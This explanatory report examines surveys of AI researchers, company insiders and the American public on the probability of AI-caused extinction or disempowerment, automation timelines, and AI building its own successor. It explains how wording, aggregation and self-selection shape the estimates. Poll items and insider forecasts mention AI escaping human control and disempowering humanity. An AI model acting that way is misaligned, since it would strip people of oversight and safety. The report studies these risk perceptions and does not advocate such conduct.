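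That majority includes people who chose the middle answer, so it doesn't mean that most researchers expected an explosion. The question was also about technology in general, so someone who expected AI software to improve explosively while factories and laboratories lagged behind could reasonably have called the argument unlikely.

The latest wave came out in September 2026, but AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, before most of the automation that the companies now report. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

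| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Mean chance of the same outcome | 16.2 per cent | 18.3 per cent |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |
| Year by which every occupation has an even chance of being fully automatable | 2116 | 2098 |

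The median risk estimate doubled, but opinion may have changed less than this suggests. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when a fairly small share of them change their answers. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. In both waves, it was far above the median because some respondents gave very high figures. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90 per cent of the 2023 answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

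Researchers also disagreed on what to do about the risk. When AI Impacts asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent a slower one.

### Why one person can expect both extremes

In 2023, AI Impacts also asked participants to assign probabilities to five long-run effects, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", of machines that could outperform people at every task. The blogger thezvi quotes the main results in *AI Impacts Survey*. About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one.

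These answers are consistent. Suppose a researcher thinks developers have a 70 per cent chance of aligning superintelligence. She expects an extremely good outcome half the time if they succeed, and an extremely bad one half the time if they fail. She should then give 35 per cent to the best category and 15 per cent to the worst. A system that could end most disease could also do enormous damage, so anyone who is confident about the system's power but unsure about alignment should give significant probability to both extremes.

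Individual answers show that many researchers are both hopeful and worried, which averages alone would hide. If every researcher gave each extreme a 20 per cent chance, the averages would be the same as if a fifth were certain of triumph, a fifth were certain of disaster, and the rest expected neither.

AI Impacts gave rapid growth in human flourishing as its example of an extremely good outcome. A researcher could think such growth very likely and still doubt that there will be a utopia.

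### How the wording changes the answer

The two dates for automation in the 2024 wave are 56 years apart, although machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. thezvi thinks the similar gap in 2023 makes no sense and would mostly ignore the later date. Perhaps people who read about "occupations" think of jobs they want humans to keep, even though AI Impacts asked what would be feasible. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the headline years also depend on how analysts fit a curve to the few pairs of years and probabilities each respondent gives, and on how they combine the curves.

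AI researchers appear much less concerned about existential risk when asked to name their main worry than when asked for a probability. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. In the 2024 wave of the AI Impacts survey, 51 per cent put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. Both results can be accurate, since a person can think a disaster fairly likely and still worry more about a current problem such as deepfakes.

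Vague definitions cause similar trouble. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, and 26 per cent said that recursive self-improvement already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews described recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which could then continue with little human involvement. Respondents could say that this had already happened if they stressed "helping", or that it was years away if they stressed "little human involvement". Nearly half of the researchers expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good, and about 10 per cent expected it to be extremely negative.

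The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP, and its report first presented 23 per cent as the experts' probability of a "rapid" progress scenario by 2030. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had asked the experts what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. If every expert were sure that 23 per cent of the panel would choose it and the rest would choose a slower one, the average answer would be 23 per cent, though nobody would expect the rapid scenario to be the panel's top choice. The institute corrected the wording after readers complained.

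### Who answers

People who care about a risk are more likely to answer questions about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was around 50 per cent. AI researchers had given a median of 5 per cent in 2023, when they answered the question that the organisers adapted. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap but not all of it, because the organisers changed the wording and asked the question more than two years later.

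A reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, raised the same worry about AI Impacts, suspecting that unconcerned researchers had not bothered to open the survey. If only a quarter of those who ignored the 2024 invitation would have put the risk at 10 per cent or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 28 per cent instead of 51. But there is also a bias in the other direction, because researchers at the leading companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample, and the interviews suggest that they expect faster progress than academics do.

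Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 extinction question and got a mean of 10.2 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of models between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Their answers varied far less than the researchers' had. But 18 per cent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. The number of models and their agreement therefore add little to the evidence from people, some of whom have also read one another's estimates.

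### What company insiders expect

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Automating AI Research* in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent or higher chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He called this a reluctant view, based mainly on public evidence. For example, Anthropic measures how much its models can speed up the training of a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

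Clark's argument depends on how much of AI research is engineering. He doesn't think AI can yet produce radically new ideas, but he believes the field advances mostly by enlarging systems, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is plausible for the next model or two. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested two months later did the engineering well and still made poor decisions about what to try, which suggests a problem with his argument. His forecast could also come true without an explosion if r is below 1.

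Clark's company, Anthropic, sells AI, and a forecast of rapid progress makes its products sound more valuable. Such a forecast also supports the case for a company that presents itself as unusually careful. On the other hand, frightening forecasts make regulation more likely, and Clark admits that he doubts society is ready. His evidence may still be right, but his interests are a reason to check it.

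Alexandr Wang gave no probability when he set out his view in November 2026, which makes it harder to assess. Common Dreams reported that he wrote that he strongly believes AI can deliver a positive future in which "all humans have greater agency and empowerment", but probably only if the whole industry leaves its default path. He also questioned the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. As the head of Meta's AI work, he knows a great deal about how such systems develop, but he has a strong interest in believing that a company like his can build them safely. His warning about the present course may be more informative than his optimism, since it reflects badly on his own industry.

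Other insiders have estimated the chance of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put it above 10 per cent within a decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In interviews published by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 per cent, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said about 50 per cent. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its participants through its own contacts and that safety staff were overrepresented. Mary Phuong of DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

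Hubinger's and Nanda's figures are close to the median in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, so this level of concern is not limited to the AI companies. But Hubinger's estimate implies a more immediate danger, because it covers only extinction within ten years, while the AI Impacts question set no deadline and included disempowerment.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

I. J. Good's guess of 1978 was much too early. Researchers in recent surveys have tended to move their dates closer. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports that the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061 in the 2016 wave and by 2059 in the 2022 wave. The date moved to 2047 in 2023 and to 2042 in 2024. The 12-year change between 2022 and 2023 means at least one of those forecasts was a poor guide, though AI Impacts had also widened its sample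 from two venues to six.

Some shorter-term forecasts can already be compared with results. In 2023, researchers gave AI at least an even chance of being able to fine-tune a language model by itself by 2028. Clark cites tests from spring 2026 in which agents did this with small models, achieving about half as much improvement as human experts had. This early success is consistent with the forecast, which allowed for success at any time up to 2028. Forecasters would have to underestimate AI on many such questions before anyone could say that they do so consistently.

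The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports 2026 forecasts of when AI will succeed four times in five at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert expected this by 2030, the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predicting world events) by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. METR added a result for a newer model on 8 May, near the end of the survey, so people who answered in April relied on older evidence.

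Forecasters with a good record on such questions might still be wrong about an intelligence explosion. They can predict steady progress well for years and then miss an acceleration, or expect one that never comes.

### What the public expects and wants

The American public is much less hopeful about AI than AI experts are. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56 per cent of experts but only 17 per cent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, as Portfolio reports.

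Many also think disaster is possible. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53 per cent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought the same about it escaping human control. In a poll of 2,064 adults for Politico in September 2026, 17 per cent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, another 20 per cent saw a significant risk, and 26 per cent saw a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). "Moderate risk" might mean 5 per cent to one person and 40 per cent to another, so nobody can turn these answers into a probability. The Politico poll also took place just after a widely reported resignation from Anthropic over the danger of extinction, which may have raised the numbers.

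In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64 per cent said that developers should not create superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never create it. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition at the time. Its figure also combines people who want proof of safety first with people who never want superintelligence. Both groups would support a ban today, but they would disagree once a developer produced convincing evidence that its system was safe.
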